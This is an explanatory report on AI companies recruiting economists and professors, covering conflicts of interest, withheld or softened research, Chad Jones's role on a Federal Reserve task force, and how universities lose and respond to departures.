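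An economist who earns a salary and stock from an AI company has a conflict of interest, because their finances and career could sway what they study, find or publish. Suppose an economist at one of these companies suspects that its new AI agent is putting call-center workers out of a job. The economist could pick a safer topic instead. If they do the study, the company could refuse to release it, or an editor could change "replaced workers" to "changed how people work". A university professor planning a similar study could drop it because they hope the company will hire them.

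A university generally can't stop a professor from publishing, but a company can usually stop an employee, because employees sign confidentiality agreements and the company normally owns what they write as part of the job. Some control is reasonable, since a careless paper could reveal users' private conversations or help a competitor.

### Papers that companies held back

Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish. He compared this to working at Exxon, which he said would never let employees write whatever they wanted about climate change. He didn't really blame the companies, which in his view are "not in the business of truth-telling", but he called the restrictions a loss to society.

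Carson chairs a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited money on elections) whose backers include Anthropic and employees of leading AI companies. That gives him a reason not to embarrass the industry, which makes the charge somewhat more believable, but it could also give him a reason to embarrass his backers' competitors. He declined to name the firms, so nobody can check whether they were AI companies, whether the papers were about economics, or whether the employers had a good reason to refuse.

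The most specific account is a December 2025 Wired report on OpenAI. It cited four people who said the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company, according to Wired. Cunningham had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his profile on the website of METR, the AI evaluation organization where he now works.

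OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson told Wired that the team did rigorous analysis of AI's effects, including possible disruptions. In an internal memo, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems. Having four sources strengthens the account, but all four were anonymous, and Cunningham declined to comment. The dispute also seems to have been about a general reluctance to publish, which is harder to prove than a decision to stop a particular paper.

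Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, made a milder complaint under his own name when he left in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI had become so prominent, and checked its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy, but said that for him "the constraints have become too much".

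Brundage isn't an economist, but his account is useful because it is firsthand and fairly generous to OpenAI. The company's economic research team was also part of his group until shortly before he left, when it moved under Ronnie Chatterji. He described delay and narrowing more than censorship. An economist might experience this as repeated rounds of comments on a draft, continuing until the data are a year old.

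Some researchers leave without complaining about publishing. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 over advertisements in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Pamela Mishkin, who left in May, has criticized what the companies study and how much their usage data can show. Counting every departure would therefore exaggerate the evidence that companies block papers.

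### Amazon and Facebook

Older technology companies have also restricted research. Clark (2016) reported in *The World's Top Economists Want to Work for Amazon and Facebook* that technology companies had at first attracted well-known economists by letting them stay partly in academia. Susan Athey, Microsoft's former chief economist, told him that Amazon had become an exception and kept "a tight leash" on its economists' research. Amazon didn't respond to his request for comment.

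Amazon still built a team that Athey compared in size and quality to the economics departments of top universities. She thought its unusual data was part of the attraction, since she couldn't run an experiment on two million people at Stanford. So an AI company might be able to recruit economists without offering them much freedom to publish. But a company that hires economists to inform lawmakers gets little from papers it doesn't release, whereas Amazon mostly wanted economists to improve its business and could use their work internally.

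The Facebook case is better documented. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. On one slide, the company's researchers had written that Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that for most other problems in the survey, girls who struggled with them were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

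That reply had some merit, because a survey of how teenagers feel about an app can't show what the app caused. But outsiders could weigh both sides only because an employee leaked the research. No comparable leak has shown an AI company hiding a study of jobs.

A company can mislead readers even if every paper it publishes is accurate. Say its economists study ten occupations and find job losses in four. The company publishes all six reassuring studies and one of the four gloomy ones:

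- in the full research: job losses in 4 of 10 occupations, or 40 percent
- in the published research: job losses in 1 of 7 occupations, or 14 percent

Checking the seven published papers for mistakes wouldn't reveal the problem. A reader would have to know about the other three.

### Topics, wording and the evidence from medicine

Evidence about studies that nobody did is harder to find. OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"*, a post by its economics team, lists layoffs and the distribution of economic power among the team's topics, so the company hasn't ruled out the most sensitive subjects. The economists also promise to "not overclaim", but they don't explain who approves their papers or what happens if an executive objects.

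The same post starts from a firm belief that AI is transformational. Someone who suspects that AI will be a modest technology might not apply to that team, or might not enjoy working there. The companies' economists may therefore be freer to ask whether AI will do enormous harm than whether most customers are wasting their money. Mishkin's criticism of the companies' focus on full automation fits this pattern.

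Working for an AI company also lets economists study some questions they couldn't study outside one. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, wants to find out whether the company can steer its AI toward helping workers instead of replacing them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). He said he didn't know whether this was possible. A professor at a university could theorize about how to do it, but only someone inside an AI company could try it on a leading model.

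Any softening of a paper's wording would show up in its drafts, which companies keep private, but the final emphasis is public. Google, for example, presented its July study as evidence that AI helps workers. The researchers listed the gaps in their data, but most people who saw the headlines probably didn't read that far. Nobody has shown that Google changed the text, and independent economists also like clear headlines.

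Medicine has much better evidence on what a funder's interests do to research, because there are thousands of drug trials to compare. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined studies of such trials in a 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Trials with company funding were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 other trials had favorable results and conclusions, company-funded trials would have:

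- favorable results: about 64 of 100
- favorable conclusions: 67 of 100

The companies' trials were no worse run by the usual standards. But the companies may have compared a new drug with a weak alternative, measured the outcomes most likely to look good, or left disappointing trials unpublished. Part of the difference in results could also have an innocent explanation if companies pay mostly for trials of drugs that already look promising.

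These ratios don't transfer directly to AI companies, because a drug trial usually has an obvious favorable result, while an AI company might benefit from either a reassuring or an alarming finding about jobs. The medical evidence is mainly a reason to ask why a company's economists chose a particular comparison, as well as whether their calculations are correct.

### Researchers who hope to be hired

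Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that merely knowing tech companies are hiring can limit what people study and recommend, even before a company hires them. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said that most people on the floor had "some potential idea in their mind" of working for Anthropic one day.

This is one researcher's impression of one floor. Wanting a job also doesn't have to make someone timid, because a good critic may impress a company. But students still have a financial incentive to avoid criticizing these companies. If a doctoral student thinks there is a one in five chance of an AI company job that pays $150,000 a year more than a university, that chance is worth $30,000 a year on average. A paper that halved the chance would cost the student $15,000 a year in expected pay, even if no company complained about it.

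Access to data can create a similar dependence. In June, OpenAI started a program that lets selected outside economists use its tools and data. OpenAI (2026) says it wants credible, independent evidence, and it chooses projects partly by how well they fit the program's priorities. The projects also go through "review processes", which might only protect privacy, but the announcement doesn't rule out that OpenAI could also use them to influence conclusions. An economist who wants data for a second project has a reason to stay on good terms with the company after the first.

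Refusing all industry money is difficult too. Casper has vowed not to work for a big technology company, but he said he would be open to AI companies' money if it came through a third party, citing uncertainty about federal science funding.

### Unwelcome findings and the July statement

Anthropic's chief economist, McCrory, has said several things in public that might not help the company sell its products. At a Harvard forum in September, McCrory said that AI would probably increase inequality, according to Zhao Ying (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. In an extreme scenario, workers' share of national income would fall by about 15 percentage points, from 60% to 45%. The economy would then have to be a third larger (60 ÷ 45 = 1.33) to keep workers' total income the same.

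McCrory also discussed a tax on the tokens that AI models process. He compared it to a tax on carbon or tobacco and described it as a way to discourage excessive use of AI. His remarks are better evidence of independence than another warning about jobs, because such a tax would raise the price of what his employer sells. But he was only discussing a possible policy at a university event. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic published a study recommending a particular tax rate and the company's lobbyists then had to respond to it.

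Some findings that look bad for an AI company can also help it sell its models. McCrory said that stronger AI models had systematically got better deals when they negotiated with weaker ones, and that people didn't notice the imbalance. That is worrying for anyone with a cheap model, but it also gives them a reason to buy a more expensive one. In July, Anthropic even began an advertising campaign that featured people's fears about AI and jobs.

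A company can also benefit when its economist is right about bad news. Clark gave the example of Stan Humphries, who became chief economist of the property website Zillow as the American housing market started to fall. When others in the industry said the worst was over, Humphries would predict two more years of trouble, because Zillow thought accuracy would earn customers' respect. But Zillow hadn't caused the housing crash, so Humphries could make gloomy forecasts without blaming his employer. It is more awkward for an AI company's economist to report that Claude or ChatGPT is putting people out of work.

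The July 13 statement "We Must Act Now" is sometimes a useful test of whether company economists can speak publicly about risks. It is four sentences long, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The signers wrote that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They named large-scale job losses as a risk and big gains in living standards as an opportunity, and called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI.

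Korinek organized it with Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Chatterji and McCrory both signed. The organizers' announcement and the main news reports don't mention Chad Jones or Alex Imas, who may still have signed. The list grew from just over 200 names to nearly 2,000 within two days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

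The signatures show that people at AI companies can warn about job losses in general, but they show little else, because the statement also suited the companies. Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) named OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, among the signers, along with Google DeepMind's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. A finance chief would be unlikely to sign something that threatened the company's income. The statement doesn't blame any company or propose a specific law, and its first claim is that the companies' main product may become far more powerful.

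The warning is hard to dismiss as marketing because many of its signers, including the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, are independent. Brundage complained in 2024 that people often wrote off claims of urgency from the industry as hype, and he expected to be more persuasive from outside it.

### Jones at the Federal Reserve

Jones has to keep his role at Anthropic apart from his role advising the central bank. On July 9, nine days after he joined Anthropic, the bank named him one of three leaders of a task force on productivity and jobs. The others are Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. The task force advises the officials who set interest rates. If AI raises productivity quickly, the economy may be able to grow faster without causing inflation, so the officials could keep rates lower.

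The Federal Reserve (2026) listed Jones as a Stanford professor "currently on leave at Anthropic" and said its five task forces would operate independently. He was the only one of their 15 leaders it described as on leave at a company. Anthropic's phrase "independent expert" presumably means that he gives his own opinions and doesn't represent the company. But he has a financial interest in the subject because Anthropic employs him.

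At a hearing on July 15, Senator Tina Smith of Minnesota asked Fed chair Kevin Warsh why workers should trust a group led largely by people likely to get richer from AI. Warsh said he didn't think the three had a credibility deficit, according to FedScoop's *Fed won't outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026). He praised Jones's research on how technology affects workers and pointed out that he and 18 colleagues would make the decisions. Jones's work on extinction risk also makes it hard to call him simply a promoter of AI.

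In August, six senators objected in their *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) that all three of the task force's leaders had direct financial ties to the AI industry. Warsh had said he wanted each task force to have a "family fight" between people who disagreed. The senators argued that three people with money in the same industry couldn't provide one, and asked him to add members without such ties who could represent workers.

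The two roles conflicted on November 16, when the task force took part in a conference at the San Francisco Fed. Jones sat in the audience but didn't speak. Andreessen said this was because Anthropic was preparing to go public (Brown 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). American securities law restricts how a company can promote itself before it sells shares, and lawyers often tell employees to avoid public remarks that investors might take as coming from the company.

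This is the clearest public example of a 2026 recruit staying silent because of an employer. The reason was ordinary legal caution, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic disliked what Jones would have said. But his silence deprived the audience of his response to Andreessen, who argued at the event that regulation in health care, education and housing could keep AI from raising growth very much. Jones has spent years studying how slow parts of an economy hold back the fast ones, and might have supported that argument or pointed out bottlenecks that have nothing to do with regulation.

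Molly Kinder had worried about this in July. She told Tiku that the recruits would probably push their companies to release more data, but that the public would lose something if the recruits couldn't speak freely. She said there was no "endless bench" of experts who both understood AI deeply and had the public's trust. The task force is due to make its recommendations by the end of the year, though Warsh has warned that some of the five may be late.

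### How much does a conflict of interest reduce trust?

John Barrios, Luigi Zingales and colleagues examined the factual part of Smith's point about credibility in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025). In a randomized survey, they asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they would trust an economics paper if its authors had various conflicts of interest. On average, a conflict reduced trust in the findings by a little over a quarter, and the size of the reduction depended on the kind of conflict.

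For example, someone who would have been 60 percent confident in a finding might drop to about 45 percent. People may behave differently outside a survey, where a famous name or a striking chart could make them forget who paid for the work. The survey also measured trust rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a quarter is the right discount for a study from Anthropic or Google.

Discounting all company research by the same amount would be unfair to honest company economists, who would lose credibility however carefully they worked. They therefore have good reason to want their employers to accept outside checks.

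### Making company research easier to check

Disclosure is the easiest check to introduce. The American Economic Association requires authors who submit to its journals to name any interested party that has paid them at least $10,000 in the past three years, and to say whether anyone else had a right to review the paper before it came out. Many AI company studies appear on the company's own website and never go to a journal, so the rule doesn't apply to them. The companies could follow it voluntarily and also disclose who chose the research question and who could have stopped publication.

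Disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them the missing studies. Advance registration would help. Before looking at the data, economists would publicly record what they planned to measure, how they would define it and when they expected to report. In the example of the ten occupations, readers would see ten registered studies and seven published ones, and could ask about the other three.

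Registration also makes it harder to choose a convenient measure after seeing the results. Suppose AI has had no effect on jobs, and each measure has a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. If economists try five unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Economists often find important things they didn't plan to look for, so they should be free to publish those too if they label them as unplanned.

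A contractual right to publish would be the most direct fix for blocked papers. Universities often negotiate one when a company pays for research. The company might get 60 days to remove personal data and trade secrets, and the researchers could then publish the rest. A professor joining an AI company could ask for the same terms, and a famous one might get them. Almost any internal number could count as a trade secret, so the contract would need to name a neutral person to settle disputes. An economist whose stock hasn't vested might still hesitate to use the right, although a professor on leave has a job to return to.

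Outsiders also need data, so that people other than the company's economists can test a claim. OpenAI says its part-time economists in residence keep their university posts and "lead their own work", and Anthropic has shared data on how people use Claude. But companies may want control in return for access. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their AI models can publish, citing worries about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

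Facebook's parent company, Meta, tried most of these protections at once in a study of the 2020 American election. The outside academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. The first papers appeared in Science and Nature in 2023.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who observed the project, judged the research rigorous but called it "independence by permission". Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics relied on them to learn what data existed and what was worth requesting. Economists studying AI and jobs would have the same problem unless they could see which records a company keeps, including those on paid use by businesses, which Google left out of its July study.

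## What do universities and the public lose or gain, and how are universities responding?

Universities lose teachers, supervisors and open research when professors join AI companies, and the public loses some independent experts. These losses look much larger in computer science than in economics, where only a few professors have joined. The gains depend mostly on whether the professors come back and on what their employers let them share. Universities have responded with time limits on leave, joint appointments, shared computing and new hiring, but it is mostly too early to tell how well these work.

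### Teaching and supervision

Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley thinks the effects of this year's departures are far more serious than most people realize, according to Zhang. Ideally, he says, professors would spend time in industry, learn things they couldn't learn on campus and bring them back to the classroom. He doubts this can continue, because he expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry.

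Courses are the easier part to replace. A university that gives a professor unpaid leave saves the salary, about $525,000 over two years for an average full professor of economics. That should be enough to pay temporary lecturers, though they may know the subject less well.

Supervision is harder to replace because a two-year leave covers at least a third of a doctoral degree, and the department may have no other professor who works on the student's topic. Some professors keep advising their students while working at the company, but they may not be able to discuss that work.

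In *From Campus to Community Part Two*, Ruff (2026) argues that when a university loses a senior AI researcher, it also loses the person who would have trained the next ten, so the damage compounds. Ruff chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The essay cites Gofman and Jin's finding that universities produced fewer AI founders after tenured AI professors left, and adds that the effect was strongest for master's and doctoral students.

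The damage keeps growing only if nobody replaces the professor, and a leave of absence can delay the replacement. Suppose a professor resigns in 2026 and the university takes a year to hire a successor. If the professor instead takes two years' leave and then resigns, the successor arrives in 2029 and the gap lasts three years rather than one. Leave is better for students than resignation if the professor returns, but it can be worse if the professor doesn't.

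### Open models and open research

Anyone can download an open AI model, run it on their own computers and adapt it. Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college, warned that the West would find it harder to compete with Chinese open models if its best researchers kept leaving for companies with closed ones. Zhang gives two examples of what universities could lose. One of Sanmi Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed a well-regarded open model, Marin 32B, before Koyejo went to Meta. Rahul Jain worked on training methods for small open models before going to Google DeepMind.

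Universities had fallen behind well before this year's departures. Academic laboratories developed about 65 percent of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s, but less than 10 percent in the 2020s, according to Ning. The cost of computing probably explains much of this decline, and Stanford would have lacked Meta's computers even if Koyejo had stayed. Ruff cites a 2024 survey in which most academic AI researchers had only a few GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and a large majority couldn't run the experiments they wanted.

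Open research is a separate loss, because academics publish methods that other people use to train and run models. Technology companies have published less as competition in AI has intensified, according to Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025). This is consistent with economists' finding that researchers publish far fewer papers after they move to industry.

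The concern about open models hardly applies to economists, who don't build them. The equivalent for economists would be data and code that outsiders could use to check a result.

### Recruiting the next professors

Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, told Business Insider in September that she worried about losing faculty to AI companies. The News International reported that Kristin Harlan, the school's head of communications, disputed that the departures were harmful and said industry connections complemented the school's mission. Both could be right, since a business school can manage with two professors away for a year and still have reason to worry about losing ten more.

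Computer science departments already compete with companies for people at the start of their careers. When Larry Birnbaum of Northwestern was recruiting a promising researcher, Google arranged for the researcher to talk with its co-founder, Sergey Brin, and chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Sternlicht also describes a star doctoral student at Chicago who dropped out to take a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

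Some professors now consider the risk that students will leave early for a company when deciding whom to admit. Naomi Saphra, who was about to become an assistant professor at Boston University, planned to weigh that risk against applicants' qualifications, according to The Information. This practice could lead professors to turn down some of the best applicants and encourage others to hide their interest in industry.

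In 2011, companies and universities each hired about 41 percent of new AI PhDs. By 2022, companies hired 71 percent and universities 20 percent, according to Ning. Some newer evidence suggests a recovery in academic hiring. Ruff cites the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which found that the recent increase in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada had gone into academic jobs.

That doesn't mean most new PhDs now become academics. For example, suppose the number of graduates rises from 1,000 to 1,100, and all 100 extra graduates take university jobs:

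- before: 200 in universities and 700 in companies
- after: 300 in universities and 700 in companies

Universities would have hired half as many again, and companies would still have more than twice as many of the new graduates.

Soule thinks universities still have one big advantage because professors can pursue a question for years without pressure for commercial results. Changes to the team behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, support her view. Two years after AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize, the Financial Times reported that the company had reassigned most of the original paper's authors within the past year. Nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors had left Google, according to Ning. Pushmeet Kohli, a Google research executive, replied that the science team had widened its work without changing direction. A university would find it much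 harder to reassign a tenured professor.

### Losing people who could help govern AI

Bharat Chandar of Stanford, who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas have chosen not to work for AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they argue that AI expertise is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower", and that society risks losing the people who could govern what the companies build.

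Chandar and Frazier begin by pointing out that employees of AI companies can use models months ahead of anything the public has. At OpenAI, AI agents now do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labor. Chandar and Frazier expect the people and organizations that can use AI like this to become more productive, profitable and powerful. Friends and colleagues at their own universities have already left.

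A few months' head start matters little to economists who measure effects on employment. An unreleased model can't put many people outside the company out of work, because their employers can't use it yet. And Chandar's own study used payroll records that no AI company owns. The head start matters more for forecasts and safety rules, since a government may have to decide about a model before outsiders have had time to study it.

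A government adviser also needs to be free to answer the government's questions, and a company's employee may not be. Chad Jones's silence at the San Francisco Fed in November is a small example. Governments can hire their own experts, but they would be competing for the same people with much less money.

Chandar and Frazier have a stake in this argument because it justifies their own choice to stay outside AI companies, just as economists at those companies have a stake in believing they can do more good from inside. Their argument is still useful evidence that at least two people who work on these questions thought staying outside was worthwhile.

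### High pay for a few people

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue in a Nature essay that AI companies' huge pay offers are based on the myth of the "10x engineer", someone with ten times the impact of their peers, when most important science comes from teams. A study of papers from 1900 to 2011 found that larger teams consistently had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. The teams that Nobel laureates publish with have also grown over time.

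The cited Meta offer of $250 million over four years would pay for about 1,560 doctoral stipends a year at $40,000 each. But Meta wouldn't have spent the money on stipends if the researcher had turned it down. The practical risk is that universities copy the companies by paying a few stars much more and everyone else less.

The evidence on teams doesn't settle whether stars are worth their pay. Large teams may get the most important problems, and one very good researcher can improve everyone else's work. One of Schneier's readers made this second point by comparing star researchers to Cristiano Ronaldo, who is highly paid but still plays a team sport. The evidence on teams also applies less well to economics, because many influential papers in the field have only two or three authors.

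Sanders and Schneier want universities to spread salaries more evenly, raise the pay of graduate students and junior researchers, and limit raises for famous professors. That might keep more young people in academia, but it could also make famous professors easier for companies to hire.

They also want universities to compete on intellectual freedom, and cite studies in which industry research jobs that allow publication attracted people at salaries roughly 20 percent lower than comparable jobs that prohibit it. If professors value publishing that much, a company that banned it would have to offer about $401,000 ($321,000 ÷ 0.8) to match an average economics professor's full-year pay, which is nearly the top of Anthropic's advertised range before stock. But the AI companies let their economists publish some of their work, so the extra freedom a university can offer is worth less than 20 percent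 of salary and would do little to offset a large stock grant.

### Data that universities don't have

The public could gain if economists used their access to company data to answer questions that outsiders can't. Independent researchers do have some data. The AI Observatory, whose contributors include researchers at MIT and Stanford, combined seven existing datasets of chatbot conversations that people had agreed to share. The combined dataset has 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

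The project found that Anthropic's filter for selecting work conversations would remove 48 percent of the data, including a disproportionate share of personal and sensitive use. The companies' own reports miss this. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out a similar gap in recent usage reports from two companies, which didn't mention erotic or pornographic content. The paper relies on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with two free chatbots. WildChat's users probably know more about technology than most people.

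Independent collections of AI conversations are too small to answer many questions about jobs. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about checking insurance claims. The AI Observatory would have two or three of these, while Google's sample of 14.7 million interactions would have about 1,470. The larger sample helps the public only if a company economist can publish the findings, preferably with enough data for someone else to check them.

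### What returning professors bring back

A professor who comes back could teach students how the companies build and test their models, and tell colleagues what data to ask for. Confidentiality agreements may rule out some of this, but they can't easily restrict general skills and judgment. Douglas Finkbeiner spent a year with Anthropic and now advises Harvard's faculty on generative AI, which is encouraging. But most AI researchers who left for industry in earlier years were still there five years later.

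### Do departures open jobs for younger scholars?

Full professors of economics earn $262,782 on average, so when one resigns, the university can hire an assistant professor at $164,898 and have about $98,000 left over. The new hire may also know more about recent AI methods. But many of the 2026 recruits are only on leave, so their posts aren't vacant.

When a professor resigns, the university can keep the salary money instead of hiring a replacement. Joshua Thurow, who chairs the philosophy and classics department at the University of Texas at San Antonio, said many departments have trouble getting administrators to approve hires. He thinks approval is easier to get if the new professor will work on AI (Palmer, 2026, *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*). A department that loses a labor economist might therefore be allowed to replace them only with someone who studies AI.

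### Better decisions inside the companies

AI companies might also make better decisions if they employ people who understand AI's likely effects on workers. Some safety research is hard to do outside these companies. According to Ning, Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind because she needed its data, computing power and budget for safety research on the most capable models.

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Florida, told Palmer that companies usually listen to the philosophers they hire, offer them "wheelbarrows full of money" and let them lead research. He also said the companies had occasionally avoided research that showed possible downsides of their products. Buckner works at a university, so he is presumably relying on what friends have told him.

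There seems to be no public example so far of a company delaying a product, or changing how it sells one, because its economists expected job losses. Such a decision would be good evidence that economists have a similar influence. But companies rarely explain their decisions in that much detail, so the economists may have more influence than outsiders can see.

### Leave limits and joint appointments

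Stanford limits leave to two years, which gives departments a date to plan around, but professors can still choose not to return. Leiter reported that Ben Levinstein left Illinois permanently after going on leave. Universities could shorten the gap in teaching and supervision by asking professors to decide halfway through their leave, but some who might have come back after a second year would then resign.

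Joint appointments avoid the gap if the professor keeps teaching. Anima Anandkumar kept her post at Caltech while working for Amazon's cloud business and then for the chipmaker Nvidia. In Masters of Scale's *AI's journey from the lab to the marketplace*, she called holding both roles "really seamless" and said her group did much foundational work on AI and science at Caltech. But a professor with two demanding jobs may have less time for students, and Anandkumar's students might describe the arrangement differently.

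Joint appointments are riskier for economists who study AI's effects on jobs than for computer scientists, whose algorithms outsiders can often test. An economist who works part-time for Anthropic and publishes a paper on AI and unemployment under a university's name may look more independent than they are. The university would need to make sure readers knew about both jobs.

### Shared computing

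Over the summer, Stanford signed an agreement that gives students and professors access to Anthropic's Claude. Soule said this access wasn't enough for AI research and that the costs were rising, according to The News International. She said most university leaders share these worries and have no easy answer. If AI agents make researchers at companies much more productive, a university that can't afford many agents will fall further behind even if it keeps all its professors.

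Governments could fund more research infrastructure. Through its Genesis Mission, the US government plans to combine supercomputers, AI, quantum computing and national research facilities in one platform. The mission aims to double American research productivity within a decade, or about 7 percent growth a year, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026). The department says success depends on universities as well as government, industry and philanthropy. It is too early to tell whether the platform will persuade professors to stay at universities.

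Researchers at Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology have already worked with the national supercomputing center to build Apertus, an AI model that is free to use. They published the model, its training data and its development process. Sanders and Schneier recommend that other countries follow this approach. Apertus isn't meant to compete with the most powerful commercial models, so it is more useful to researchers who want to know how a model was built than to those who want to work on the most capable one. Neither Apertus nor a supercomputer would give economists the records companies hold of how people use AI.

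### Outside money and new posts

Universities can also seek outside money for their researchers. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, awards AI2050 fellowships for research on AI. MIT News' *MIT affiliates named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* includes the economist Lindsey Raymond, who was due to join MIT in 2026 in a post spanning economics and computer science. This kind of post could let an economist work alongside computer scientists without moving to a company. But Sanders and Schneier are wary of universities competing on pay by taking money from billionaires who also back the technology companies.

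Johns Hopkins planned to spend $2 billion over five years on a data science and AI institute with 750 doctoral students and more than 100 new tenure-track professors. By June 2025, the institute had received hundreds of applications for professorships, according to Sternlicht. If it fills all the posts, it will add more than four times as many professors as the 22 that The Atlantic counted leaving for AI companies in 2026, though most of the new professors will probably be less experienced than those who left. While expanding in AI, Johns Hopkins also cut about 2,000 jobs in 2025 after losing $800 million in federal funding.

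By mid-October 2026, more than a dozen philosophy departments had also advertised tenure-track posts in the philosophy of AI that fall, including those at Purdue, Georgia Tech and the University of Illinois at Chicago. Thurow told Palmer that he had never seen one area "so dominate" what departments wanted. Part of the demand comes from students. Buckner said his department easily fills its undergraduate course on ethics, data and technology.

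These posts give young philosophers a reason to stay in academia, but the companies are recruiting from the same small field. Buckner said that technology companies had already hired half of his friends in the field.
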